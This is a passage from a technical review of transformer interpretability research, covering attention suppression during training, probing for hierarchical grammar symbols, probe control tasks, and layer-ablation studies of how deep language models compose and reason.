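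Here $\mathcal L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for filling in hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it.

In ordinary training, attention heads that track grammatical relations appeared abruptly. Soon afterwards, accuracy began to rise quickly on BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three training runs. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which each model was fine-tuned.

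| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy by seven points and removed its sudden rise. Guessing gives 0.50 on BLiMP, so the suppressed models kept about 70 per cent of the ordinary models' margin over chance. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar therefore seems too strong for the final models. They also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some grammatical abilities.

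The penalty discourages a word from attending to the words most useful for predicting it, which could reduce accuracy even if specialised heads had no special role. Penalising attention between equally close but unrelated words would help to separate this effect from any effect of losing specialised heads.

The models with promoted syntactic attention are more informative about scores, because attending more to grammatical relations did not improve their BLiMP results and made their loss and GLUE results much worse. Among ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and language ability. So the amount of structure in a model's attention was a poor guide to its ability, even though suppressing that structure did harm.

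The effect of suppressing syntactic attention also depended on when the suppression ended. Models with syntactic attention suppressed for only the first 3,000 steps did slightly better than ordinary ones, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns earlier if syntactic attention is unavailable. Results were worst when the suppression was lifted at around 6,000 steps, while the model was acquiring that other strategy.

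In their bracket experiments, Wen and colleagues penalised a model during training if its predictions changed when they put matched brackets in front of a sequence. This made attention more balanced and improved accuracy on long sequences. The penalty pushed attention towards the cancellation that the task requires, not towards the stack-like pattern.

A similar experiment could test Liu's claim. The specialisation score is a differentiable function of the attention weights, so one could add a multiple of layer 0's score to the training loss and measure accuracy on new combinations of known rules. If suppressing the score in layer 0 reduced that accuracy more than suppressing it in other layers, this would be evidence that specialisation in layer 0 matters. If accuracy were just as high with the score near zero, this would count against the claim.

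Later work has followed up parts of Chen and colleagues' study. Catteau and colleagues based their BERT experiments on its measurements of syntactic attention, and found that specialised heads emerged and then plateaued regardless of when training stopped. This supports the observation that such heads emerge abruptly, but it doesn't test whether grammar depends on them. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reused the penalty in two-layer GPT-2 models, together with one against induction heads, to test whether suppressing such heads keeps a model's predictions closer to human reading behaviour. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. This study doesn't replicate the grammar result either.

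### Redirecting heads in trained models

Interventions after training give mixed results. Timkey and Linzen measured how strongly GPT-2 small treats the true subject of a sentence as the subject. On their scale, 1 matches a sentence containing only the true subject, and 0 matches a sentence containing only the distractor noun. Forcing the four subject-verb heads to attend to the distractor reduced the average score from 0.94 to 0.72. If these heads alone determined the subject, the average should have fallen below 0.5.

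They also redirected four randomly chosen heads. On the measure based on pairs of continuations, the random heads had the larger effect in 12 per cent of resampled comparisons, so the syntactic heads were not significantly more important. On a measure that uses the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5 per cent, so the difference was significant at their 5 per cent threshold. The study shows that the information reaches the prediction by other routes, but it can't show that syntactic heads are generally unimportant because it uses only 48 sentences of one type and one small model.

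*Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports a contrasting result. It studies a model that had learned to transform sentences according to instructions in a prefix, and some of the model's heads looked up the instruction for a particular grammatical relation. Blocking those heads from attending to the prefix reduced accuracy for many of the matching relations, while blocking random heads, or look-up heads for other relations, had very little effect. One likely reason for the difference is that the instruction appears only in the prefix, whereas in an ordinary sentence many heads and layers can pass on information about the subject.

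Timkey and Linzen also raise the possibility that GPT-2's syntactic heads mattered more earlier in training and are now partly a leftover. They couldn't check this, because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of two Pythia models, whose checkpoints are available, with ten seeds for the smaller one. The models learned agreement early, but the heads responsible for it often changed after performance had stabilised. In the larger model, two heads controlled agreement early in training, and a different head controlled it later.

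## Measuring what each layer represents

If a network computes hidden symbols, they are in the vectors it passes from layer to layer, whereas attention weights show only where each position reads from. One way to look for the symbols is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the hidden symbol above a token from that token's vector. Another is to change the input in two ways, one that keeps a hidden symbol and one that replaces it, and compare how much the vector changes in each case.

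### Probing for ancestors

Garnier-Brun and colleagues probed masked transformers with four layers and one attention head per layer. Their trees had four levels of rules and therefore 16 tokens. The grammar used the same four symbols and rules at every level. Each symbol had four of the sixteen possible pairs as expansions, so every pair was valid and every string was grammatical. The tree affected the statistics of the data only because the rules had unequal probabilities.

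The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a transformer to fill in one masked token per sequence and then froze its weights.
2. They recorded the vectors after each layer for 16,384 sequences with known trees.
3. For every combination of layer and level, they trained a separate probe with 64 hidden units. The probe received the vector at one position and had to name that token's ancestor at the chosen level.
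4. They measured the probe's accuracy on other sequences.

At layer 0, accuracy was high for the level-1 symbols and fell for higher levels. At layer 1, it was high for levels 1 and 2, and each further layer added one level. The training task doesn't require this order, since the network only has to predict the masked token correctly.

Above the matching level, accuracy should decline but stay above chance. Suppose the vector at position 1 of the eight-token example contains the symbol G but nothing about the neighbouring pair. The level-2 symbol must then be D or E, so a probe can be right half the time, compared with a third for guessing. It can be right every time only if information from the whole four-token block has reached position 1.

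A probe might also do the composing itself. If layer 0 only copied a token's sibling to its position, a probe with 64 hidden units could easily learn which of the sixteen pairs belongs to which symbol. This is less plausible at higher levels, because there are 65,536 possible eight-token blocks and the labelled sequences contain at most half that many.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues offer two arguments against this explanation. First, all the probes for a given level were trained on the same sequences, so the differences between layers must come from the vectors. Second, the order of the levels was still visible when they trained probes on only the first and last positions and tested them on all sixteen. Accuracy fell somewhat in this test, which they attribute to the probes' difficulty in separating symbol from position at places not included in training.

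As further evidence, learning to name the root took far fewer labelled sequences when they started from the frozen masked model than when they trained a transformer from scratch. We would expect little difference if the frozen vectors had contained little more than raw tokens.

### Filtered trees and belief propagation

Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared predictions with belief propagation on ordinary and random sequences, and also ran a stricter test using what they call filtering. They cut the upper part of the tree and drew the symbols below the cut independently given the root, each with the probabilities it would have had in the full tree. Depending on where they cut, this left correlated blocks of eight, four or two tokens, or single tokens that depended only on the root.

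They then trained transformers to predict the root on one kind of tree and tested them on another. The transformers' accuracy matched that of belief propagation using the *training* tree's rules, even though those rules are no longer optimal on the test data. Matching an ideal predictor's mistakes is better evidence of a shared computation than matching its correct answers, because many methods can reach the same correct answer.

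Filtering also provides a good baseline for attention because it changes only the correlations, while the sequence length, the network and the probabilities of individual symbols stay the same. When each token depended only on the root, the average attention maps of the masked models were nearly uniform. With correlated pairs, the models attended to nearest neighbours, and with larger blocks the attention patterns grew to about the size of the block. On full trees, each successive layer attended over larger blocks. So these patterns reflect the correlations in the data, not just the architecture.

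They could still depend on position alone. Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe a hand-built transformer that, like Nandakumar and colleagues', uses purely positional attention and leaves the rules to the feed-forward network. Each position reads evenly from the block next to its own: first the sibling token, then the neighbouring pair, then the neighbouring four tokens, and finally the other half. If $m_b$ is the probability that the position's own block stands for symbol $b$, and $\bar m_c$ is the probability that the neighbouring block stands for $c$, then the probability of parent $a$ is

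$$m'_a\propto\sum_{b,c}M_{abc}\,m_b\,\bar m_c,$$

where $M_{abc}$ is the probability that $a$ expands into $bc$. (This is for a block on the left. For one on the right, $b$ and $c$ change places.)

The construction avoids belief propagation's downward pass by storing the probability of each value of the missing token given each possible parent symbol. Each further layer replaces the parent with the next ancestor up, so the computation has the answer when it reaches the root. With four symbols and four levels, this requires vectors of length 28, and the trained models used vectors of length 128. Garnier-Brun and colleagues present the construction as proof that such a solution exists, and do not claim that it describes exactly what their trained networks compute.

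### Comparison with Liu's single layers

On this account, every layer adds one level of the tree, whereas Liu reports that composition is concentrated in a single layer. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the specialisation score would make composition look concentrated even in a network that builds the tree level by level. The table shows the reconstructed score, the variance of mean attention weights, for Garnier-Brun and colleagues' construction.

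| Layer | Reads from | Computes | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sibling token | Level 1 | 0.188 | 75% |
| 1 | Neighbouring pair | Level 2 | 0.047 | 19% |
| 2 | Neighbouring four tokens | Level 3 | 0.012 | 5% |
| 3 | Other half | Root | 0.003 | 1% |

Each layer does the same kind of computation, but layer 0 gets three quarters of the total score because the score penalises attention to larger blocks.

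This could help to explain the high scores in the first two layers of Liu's causal model. It can't explain the masked model, where the last layer scored highest. That model is also the closer counterpart to Garnier-Brun and colleagues' networks, which were all bidirectional. Several other differences could matter:

| | Garnier-Brun and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Same four symbols and rules at every level, unequal probabilities | Random Hierarchy Model, with vocabulary size and number of rules not given |
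| Task of the masked model | One masked token | Masked tokens and the root |
| Layers and levels | Four of each | Six layers, number of levels unclear |
| Heads per layer | One | Four |
| Measure | Accuracy of probes | Variance of attention |

The training task is a likely explanation. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers to predict only the root, the attention maps no longer showed a clear division of labour between layers. They point out that the root classifier reads all positions at once, so no single vector has to contain every level. Liu's masked models learned both tasks.

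Spare layers could also affect the scores. When filtering left fewer levels than the network had layers, some attention layers appeared to go unused. A six-layer model on a three-level tree would have three spare layers, which might explain the low scores of about 0.08 in layers 2 and 3 of Liu's masked model. The model might also use spare layers to work up the tree and then back down, so it could read from siblings again at the end. That would raise the last layer's score, but this is speculation.

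A transformer doesn't need a separate layer for each level of the tree. Transformers with fewer than four layers could predict the root of a four-level tree with optimal accuracy, although they needed more data. Liu's models, which have four heads per layer, could also combine levels by looking up whole blocks. Training probes on Liu's models, or computing the specialisation score for Garnier-Brun and colleagues' models, would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different measures.

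### Invariance to synonyms

An accurate probe doesn't show that a layer represents synonyms the same way. A probe can predict G if the network has replaced the synonyms xy and zx with a common code, which is hierarchical abstraction, but it can also predict G if the layer's vector just contains both tokens of xy.

Cagnetta and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison of transformers with convolutional networks, measure this difference directly. They take a sequence $x$ and apply a change $T$ to its tree, which gives a new sequence $Tx$. If $h(x)$ is the vector at some layer and position, the similarity before and after the change is

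$$q_T=\mathbb E_x\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(Tx)\big],\qquad \hat h(x)=\frac{h(x)-\mathbb E[h]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[h]}}.$$

Subtracting the mean removes whatever all sequences have in common. If Var is the total variance over all components of the vector, then $q_T$ is 1 when the change has no effect on the vector and 0 when the new vector is unrelated to the old one.

They use three kinds of change. The first replaces one visible token. The second replaces a hidden symbol with a random one and generates a new block of tokens below it. The third keeps the hidden symbol and draws a new rule for expanding it, which often changes the tokens but never what they stand for. The first pair of tokens in the example grammar shows why the last two are needed together. If each symbol or token has its own coordinate, the similarities are:

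| What the vector contains | New rule, same symbol | New symbol |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden symbol (G, H or I) | 1 | 0 |
| The two tokens of the pair | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only tokens from elsewhere | 1 | 1 |

A random draw can return the original rule or symbol, so the second row has 1/4 instead of a negative number. Compared with a vector that represents the hidden symbol, one that ignores the pair does just as well on the rule test, and one that only contains the tokens changes just as much when the symbol is replaced. Only abstraction produces both high similarity in the rule test and low similarity in the symbol test.

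Cagnetta and colleagues applied the measure to four-layer transformers that had attention layers but no feed-forward networks and predicted the last of 16 tokens. The grammars had 24 symbols per level and six rules per symbol, so each could generate about 11 trillion sequences, and the transformers trained on new sequences at every step. Apart from the root, the last token depends directly on only its sibling and its ancestors' siblings, which are four symbols in total. The researchers changed these four symbols, and the rules below the hidden ones, one at a time.

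At the first sharp drop in the loss, every similarity rose to nearly 1 except the one for replacing the token just before the last, so the network was using only that token at this stage. As training continued, the final layer became sensitive to the hidden symbols one after another, from the bottom of the tree upwards. The similarity for a new rule also fell at each of these steps, but then rose back towards 1. This pattern indicates abstraction, and it appeared level by level. Convolutional networks showed the same sequence.

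The result is strong evidence that these transformers end up treating synonyms alike, but it doesn't show which layer achieves this, because the published curves follow the final layer during training. Invariance is also least surprising in the final layer, because the network computes its prediction directly from that layer's vector, and synonyms call for the same prediction. Any network that predicted well, whatever its method, would therefore have an at least partly invariant final vector.

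Applying the measure to every layer would be more informative. In a network that adds one level per layer, layer 0 should be insensitive to the rules at the bottom of the tree but still respond to a new rule for D, because replacing GH with II changes the level-1 symbols. Layer 1 should be insensitive to both. If layer 0 of Liu's causal model extracted abstract structure at all levels, it should be insensitive to both kinds of rule but respond strongly to new symbols. The vector should come from a position outside the altered block, since the residual stream inside the block may still contain the original token.

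### Tree distance and depth in language models

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) looks for hierarchy in much larger models. Each prompt shows a binary tree of three or seven nodes with shuffled numbers, and the model must write the shortest path between two nodes or through three. The probes use the model's vectors at the node numbers in its answer, reduced to their ten main directions of variation.

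One probe projects these vectors into a space of up to five dimensions, where the distance between two vectors should equal the number of steps between their nodes in the tree. The other finds a single direction that should give a node's depth, or distance from the root. The table shows each model's best layer under the five-dimensional distance probe. The reasoning models are versions of Qwen, a family of open language models, and were trained to write out their reasoning before answering.

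| Model | Correct paths | Mean squared error, distance | Correlation, depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5 billion parameters | 23% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7 billion | 71% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning, 14 billion | 89% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat, 14 billion | 18% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

The distance probe works better in models that solve the task more often. The depth results are weak. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in depth, and the correlation hardly differs between the best and worst models in the table.

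The distance probe may be detecting each node's position in the answer rather than a map of the tree. It compares nodes within one answer, and along a shortest path the number of steps between two nodes equals the difference between their positions. Position alone would be enough for the half of the examples that ask for a single path, and for many pairs in the rest. This would also explain why the distance probe still worked on deeper trees while the correlation for depth was only 0.2 to 0.3, and why the probe worked better on correct answers.

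Dawes and colleagues compare their probes with versions tested on shuffled nodes, but shuffling also breaks the link between distance and position in the list. They also plot paths that return to the same node, which list position alone would not explain, but they chose these examples for their quality. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more suitable control for a similar problem. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so recognising the position does not raise a probe's score above the control. A similar control for the distance probe could shuffle distances only among pairs equally far apart in the answer.

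Dawes and colleagues also tested whether the models use what the probes find. They removed the distance probe's five dimensions and the depth direction from the vectors in one layer while the model wrote its answer. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six main directions of variation in the model's written reasoning. The comparison shows that the six probe dimensions matter, but not that they matter because they contain the tree. They come from ten directions that account for about 90 per cent of the variation in most layers, so removing them probably removes much other information too. Removing six random dimensions from within those ten would be a stricter control.

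The results on other tasks are mixed. For school mathematics problems, a language model identified which reasoning steps depended on which. On problems the reasoning model had solved, removing the distance dimensions lowered its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while removing random dimensions lowered it by 2.7. For the chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. On 82 questions about common ancestors in trees, removing the probe's dimensions made 16 correct answers wrong and 16 wrong answers correct, so accuracy stayed at 40 per cent. Dawes and colleagues call the evidence outside their main task supportive but exploratory.

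### What a successful probe can miss

Dawes and colleagues also varied the number of directions available to the probes. With 50 instead of ten, the probes became more accurate, but removing the dimensions they found changed the model's output less, so higher probe accuracy doesn't necessarily mean greater relevance to the computation.

One reason is that the probe itself can learn the task. Since the tokens determine the entire tree, a probe could in principle compute every hidden symbol from any vector that preserves the tokens. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used the same label wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these labels, so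 a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real task but only 71.2 per cent on the control. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised the first probe's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

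Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe predict parts of speech even if the layer doesn't represent them better. This weakens Garnier-Brun and colleagues' argument that comparisons between layers are fair because the probes had the same training data. However, easier access to tokens would favour the early layers, where their probes failed on the upper levels. The bias could inflate the result for level 1 in layer 0, but it is unlikely to have produced the overall order.

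An artificial grammar allows a sharper control. The example grammar sorts six pairs of tokens into three groups of synonyms, with two pairs in each group, and there are 14 other ways to do this. One could train the same probe on each wrong grouping. If the probe learned these as easily as the right one, it would be identifying token pairs, but if it learned only the right one, the network must have made synonyms more alike than other pairs.

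Low selectivity doesn't show that the symbol is absent, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method reached 74 per cent on random parts of speech. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation contains nothing useful for a random task. A transformer's vectors often still identify the original token, so a layer can represent G clearly and still make the wrong groupings easy to learn.

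Control tasks also can't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but changing those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, even though probes read the count poorly. Researchers who chose the layer where the probe worked best would therefore have picked one where these vectors don't affect the answer.

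Even in the right layer, a probe may pick out the wrong direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions, and accuracy doesn't show which, if any, the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that linear probes without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can be accurate and still pick directions that fail when researchers intervene on them. When the penalty was chosen for its effect under intervention, the probes mostly picked directions that worked, and the activations varied strongly along these directions. The paper therefore recommends choosing the penalty this way instead of by accuracy.

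## Measuring what each layer contributes

A probe can find a hidden symbol that no later computation uses. To test whether a layer affects the model's output, researchers skip the layer, set its weights to zero or corrupt its output, and measure what changes. These layer ablations usually affect everything the layer computes, whereas Dawes and colleagues removed only the few directions they had found with probes.

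### Skipping a layer

Let $u_n$ be the update that layer $n$ adds to the vectors. Skipping layer $s$ means leaving out $u_s$, so the next layer still receives everything the earlier layers added. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the effect in four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the intact model and record every layer's update.
2. Run the same prompt again, but pass the vectors through layer $s$ unchanged.
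3. Let the later layers run on the altered vectors and record their new updates, $\bar u_n$.
4. For each later layer, compute the relative change $\lVert\bar u_n-u_n\rVert/\lVert u_n\rVert$.

A value of 0 means that layer $n$ makes the same update with or without layer $s$. The researchers took the largest value over all positions and prompts, because a layer might matter only for an occasional difficult step. They also measured how much the output probabilities changed.

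A layer can affect the output by improving the prediction at the current position or by computing something that later positions use. To isolate its effect on later positions, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a chosen position and measured changes only after it. In the eight-token example, one could skip a layer at positions 1 to 4 and measure changes at positions 5 to 7. If the layer had combined G and H into D at position 4, D would no longer be available from that position to later ones. If the layer had only improved the prediction of token 5, skipping it would change nothing at the later positions.

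Csordás and colleagues ran most of these tests on Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, using ten school mathematics problems. Layers in the second half of the model influenced later layers much less than layers in the first half did, but they were just as important for the current prediction. They had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute results for later use.

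Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed the same division. Qwen 3 32B was a partial exception. Its late layers also had little effect on later predictions, but its early layers seemed to work independently of one another until about layer 40, where a single layer gathered most of the information from earlier tokens.

### The depth score

If a model solves a problem step by step inside the network, each step needs the result of the one before, so longer chains of steps should involve later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the mean layer index weighted by importance:

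$$d=\frac{\sum_n n\,e_n}{\sum_n e_n}.$$

Here $e_n$ is the importance of layer $n$, measured by how much skipping that layer changes later layers, or the output, at later tokens. The table gives four invented examples for a six-layer model.

| Importance of layers 0 to 5 | Depth score |
|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4, 1, 1, 0 | 1.05 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 2.10 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 2.50 |
| 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 2.50 |

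The score doubles from the first row to the second because later layers account for more of the total importance. The last two rows have the same score although the important layers are completely different, so each layer's importance should accompany the score. Doubling every layer's importance would not change the score.

Csordás and colleagues computed the score for MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, and for MQuAKE, whose questions require a chain of facts. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level and each number of facts, or hops. In Llama 3.1, the score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

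They also replaced one token's vector at a single layer with an average vector. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens stayed important until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. If the model had worked through the calculation layer by layer, the numbers for the later steps should have stayed important for longer.

The depth score could still miss some composition, because it measures only effects on later tokens. In the eight-token example, a causal model predicts the last token at position 7. A layer that combined D with the right half of the tree only at that position would have an importance of zero, because no later position uses the result. The skipping test that includes the current token doesn't exclude such effects, and in that test too, the late layers hardly built on one another. However, Csordás and colleagues didn't use that version to compare difficulty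 levels.

The sample of questions also limits the result. Twenty examples per step may be too few to detect a small shift. A random selection can include questions the model fails to answer, and there is no reason to expect deeper computation on those.

### When models do use more layers

The same paper contains evidence that the number of layers a model uses can depend on the problem. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic. Some were standard transformers and others were MoEUTs, which reuse the same weights in successive layers. In all of them, deeper steps of a calculation used more layers, though the effect was stronger in the MoEUTs. Models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers than models trained to predict the questions as well.

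Fine-tuning an existing model made much less difference. After 10,000 training steps on arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B used more depth for only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

The evidence from models trained from scratch is limited, because Csordás and colleagues inspected just four examples, by eye. It is still more relevant to Liu's claim than the results on Llama 3.1, since Liu's models are also small transformers trained on an artificial task. It is also consistent with Garnier-Brun and colleagues' finding that successive layers represent successive levels of the tree.

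Two later papers re-examined the results on pretrained models. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, support the findings of Csordás and colleagues. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on everyday language understanding, school mathematics and competition mathematics. They conclude that models don't use more layers for harder tasks, or when they are trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

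Hu and colleagues' estimates of depth vary with the measure. For one 28-layer model on school mathematics, they place the end of the main computation either at layer 20, where updates start to reinforce the existing vectors, or at layer 26, where predictions taken directly from a layer begin to resemble the final ones. With a third measure, their estimate for a 1.5-billion-parameter model is layer 20, layer 1 or layer 24, depending on which of the three tasks they use. They acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable. In all three 14-billion-parameter models, the estimate based on updates is three to five layers later for mathematics than for everyday language, which could reflect difficulty or any other difference between the tasks.

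In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree. They tested models on CLUTRR stories that require combining two to ten family relations. Each story ends just before the answer, which is a single token, so the model can't write down intermediate results. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, predictions taken from intermediate layers began to improve several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and were inaccurate at every length.

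They also traced how information moves between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the vector from the original story at one position and one layer. If restoring it at the changed word brings back the original answer, later positions still depend on reading the relation from there. In most of the pretrained models, information moved from the changed word to later positions at earlier layers when the story was longer.

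This could be compatible with a constant depth score. If a longer chain makes a model start combining information earlier, the early layers become more important and the depth score should, if anything, fall. The tracing results also need some caution because the original stories contained only brothers and sisters, so a longer chain didn't necessarily require a harder inference. In a repeat with more varied relations, information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer arrived earlier at the final position.

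Curth and colleagues found clearer differences after fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they updated all the weights, correct answers for longer chains appeared at later layers. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, correct answers appeared at similar layers for chains of all lengths, although the models still used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

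Only the models with the smaller changes, which used their depth less adaptively, kept their accuracy on chains of 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that the more adaptive models had no spare layers for the longer chains. Their result suggests that the way a model uses its layers may not be a reliable measure of how well it generalises, although Liu uses specialisation as such a measure.

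### Where language models reason

Studies that intervene on layers disagree about where reasoning takes place. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) identifies a few critical layers. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) places reasoning in the last third of the network. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of stages from early to late layers.

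Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, found that composition is spread across the network. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, found the largest effect at layer 6 of a 28-layer model.

| Study | Task | Intervention | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Mathematics with written steps | Set all of one layer's weights to zero | Layer 23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, layers 15 and 18 in Llama 3.1 8B; accuracy falls by 60 to 80% |
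| Li and colleagues | Mathematics in text only | Skip one layer | Last third of the layers |
| Chen, Yan and colleagues | True-or-false logic, immediate answer | Replace the updates for one part of the prompt with their mean | Facts early, expressions in the middle, query late |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | Predicting words from definitions, synonyms and broader terms | Merge the vectors of words that form a phrase | Spread out, with most damage in early and middle layers |
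| Sahoo and colleagues | School mathematics | Add noise to one layer's output | Layer 6, with a score of 0.34 |

Layer 23 is in the last third of Qwen's 28 layers, and its importance can be consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers do little for later tokens. Nepal and colleagues removed the layer for every token of a written solution, so even if it only refines the current prediction, removing it affects every step.

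Writing out the steps also moves some of the composition outside the layers, because the model can read its intermediate results back as input. Tests that require an immediate answer, like those of Curth and colleagues or Chen, Yan and colleagues, are more informative about composition within a single pass through the network.

It is also unclear what the critical layers do. Nepal and colleagues give sample answers to a question about how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen still worked out a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and correctly tried to divide 120 by it, but got 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also used a sensible method but calculated 20/8 as 4. In these two examples, the models could still plan the solution but failed at arithmetic, so the layers might be critical for arithmetic rather than for combining steps.

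Nepal and colleagues found the same critical layers after instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning, so the location of these layers doesn't seem to depend much on later training. They also removed each layer's attention and feed-forward network separately. At layer 18 of Llama, removing attention had little effect, while removing the feed-forward network did almost as much damage as removing the whole layer. A specialisation score computed from attention could easily miss such a layer.

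Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues followed Nepal and colleagues' approach and tested on the same two mathematics benchmarks. Dividing the networks into thirds, as they do, puts Qwen's critical layer in the last third and both of Llama's in the middle third. The importance of late layers may therefore be more a property of particular models than of mathematical reasoning.

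The evidence from Li and colleagues is also less visual than their title suggests, because they used mathematics problems without images to find the layers involved in reasoning. To find the layers involved in vision, they swapped the vectors of image tokens between two pictures that differed in one feature. The effects were strongest in early and middle layers. In a separate experiment, freezing either the middle or the late layers during reinforcement learning removed most of the improvement from that training. This is evidence about which weights need to change during training, but the model may do its reasoning in different layers.

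The method of scoring answers can change which layers look important. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B and tested both on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the same models had to generate answers to the same questions, removing middle or late layers also hurt performance substantially.

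The stages that Chen, Yan and colleagues describe may be compatible with a few layers being critical, because their experiment ablated each part of the prompt separately. A typical prompt gives facts (A is true and B is false), an expression (C is "not A or not B") and a query asking for C. They ablated a part by replacing the attention and feed-forward updates at its tokens with an average over the prompt. Ablating the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late layers. Four models from three families showed this order on problems with one or two steps.

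The order of the prompt could have produced these stages, so Chen, Yan and colleagues also put the expression before the facts. The facts still mattered at earlier layers than the expression. This control is useful, but it complicates the interpretation because, in a causal model, the expression's tokens can't attend to facts that come after them and so cannot contain the result of evaluating the expression. Their importance in the middle layers must come from preparing or supplying the expression for later tokens.

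The analysis covers only pairs of prompts in which the model correctly answered both the original and a version with the opposite answer. When the facts came first, Qwen 3 8B got both right in 75 per cent of pairs, Llama 3.1 8B in 38 per cent and Mistral 7B in 35 per cent. Random guessing would get both right in 25 per cent of pairs, so many of the selected answers from Llama and Mistral could be lucky guesses.

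Aljaafari and colleagues tested composition more directly by pooling the words of a phrase into a single vector, in eight models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. Pooling reduced performance substantially, and more so in larger models. If a layer had already combined the words into one meaning, the single vector might have been enough for the layers after it. The researchers conclude that models delay combining words and distribute the process over many layers.

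However, pooling can also disrupt a model after it has composed a phrase. In a causal model, the last word's vector may hold the meaning of the whole phrase, while the earlier words still have their own vectors. Averaging these vectors would dilute the composed meaning and remove details that other parts of the network need. The result is good evidence that the models rely on separate word vectors, but weaker evidence about where they compose meaning.

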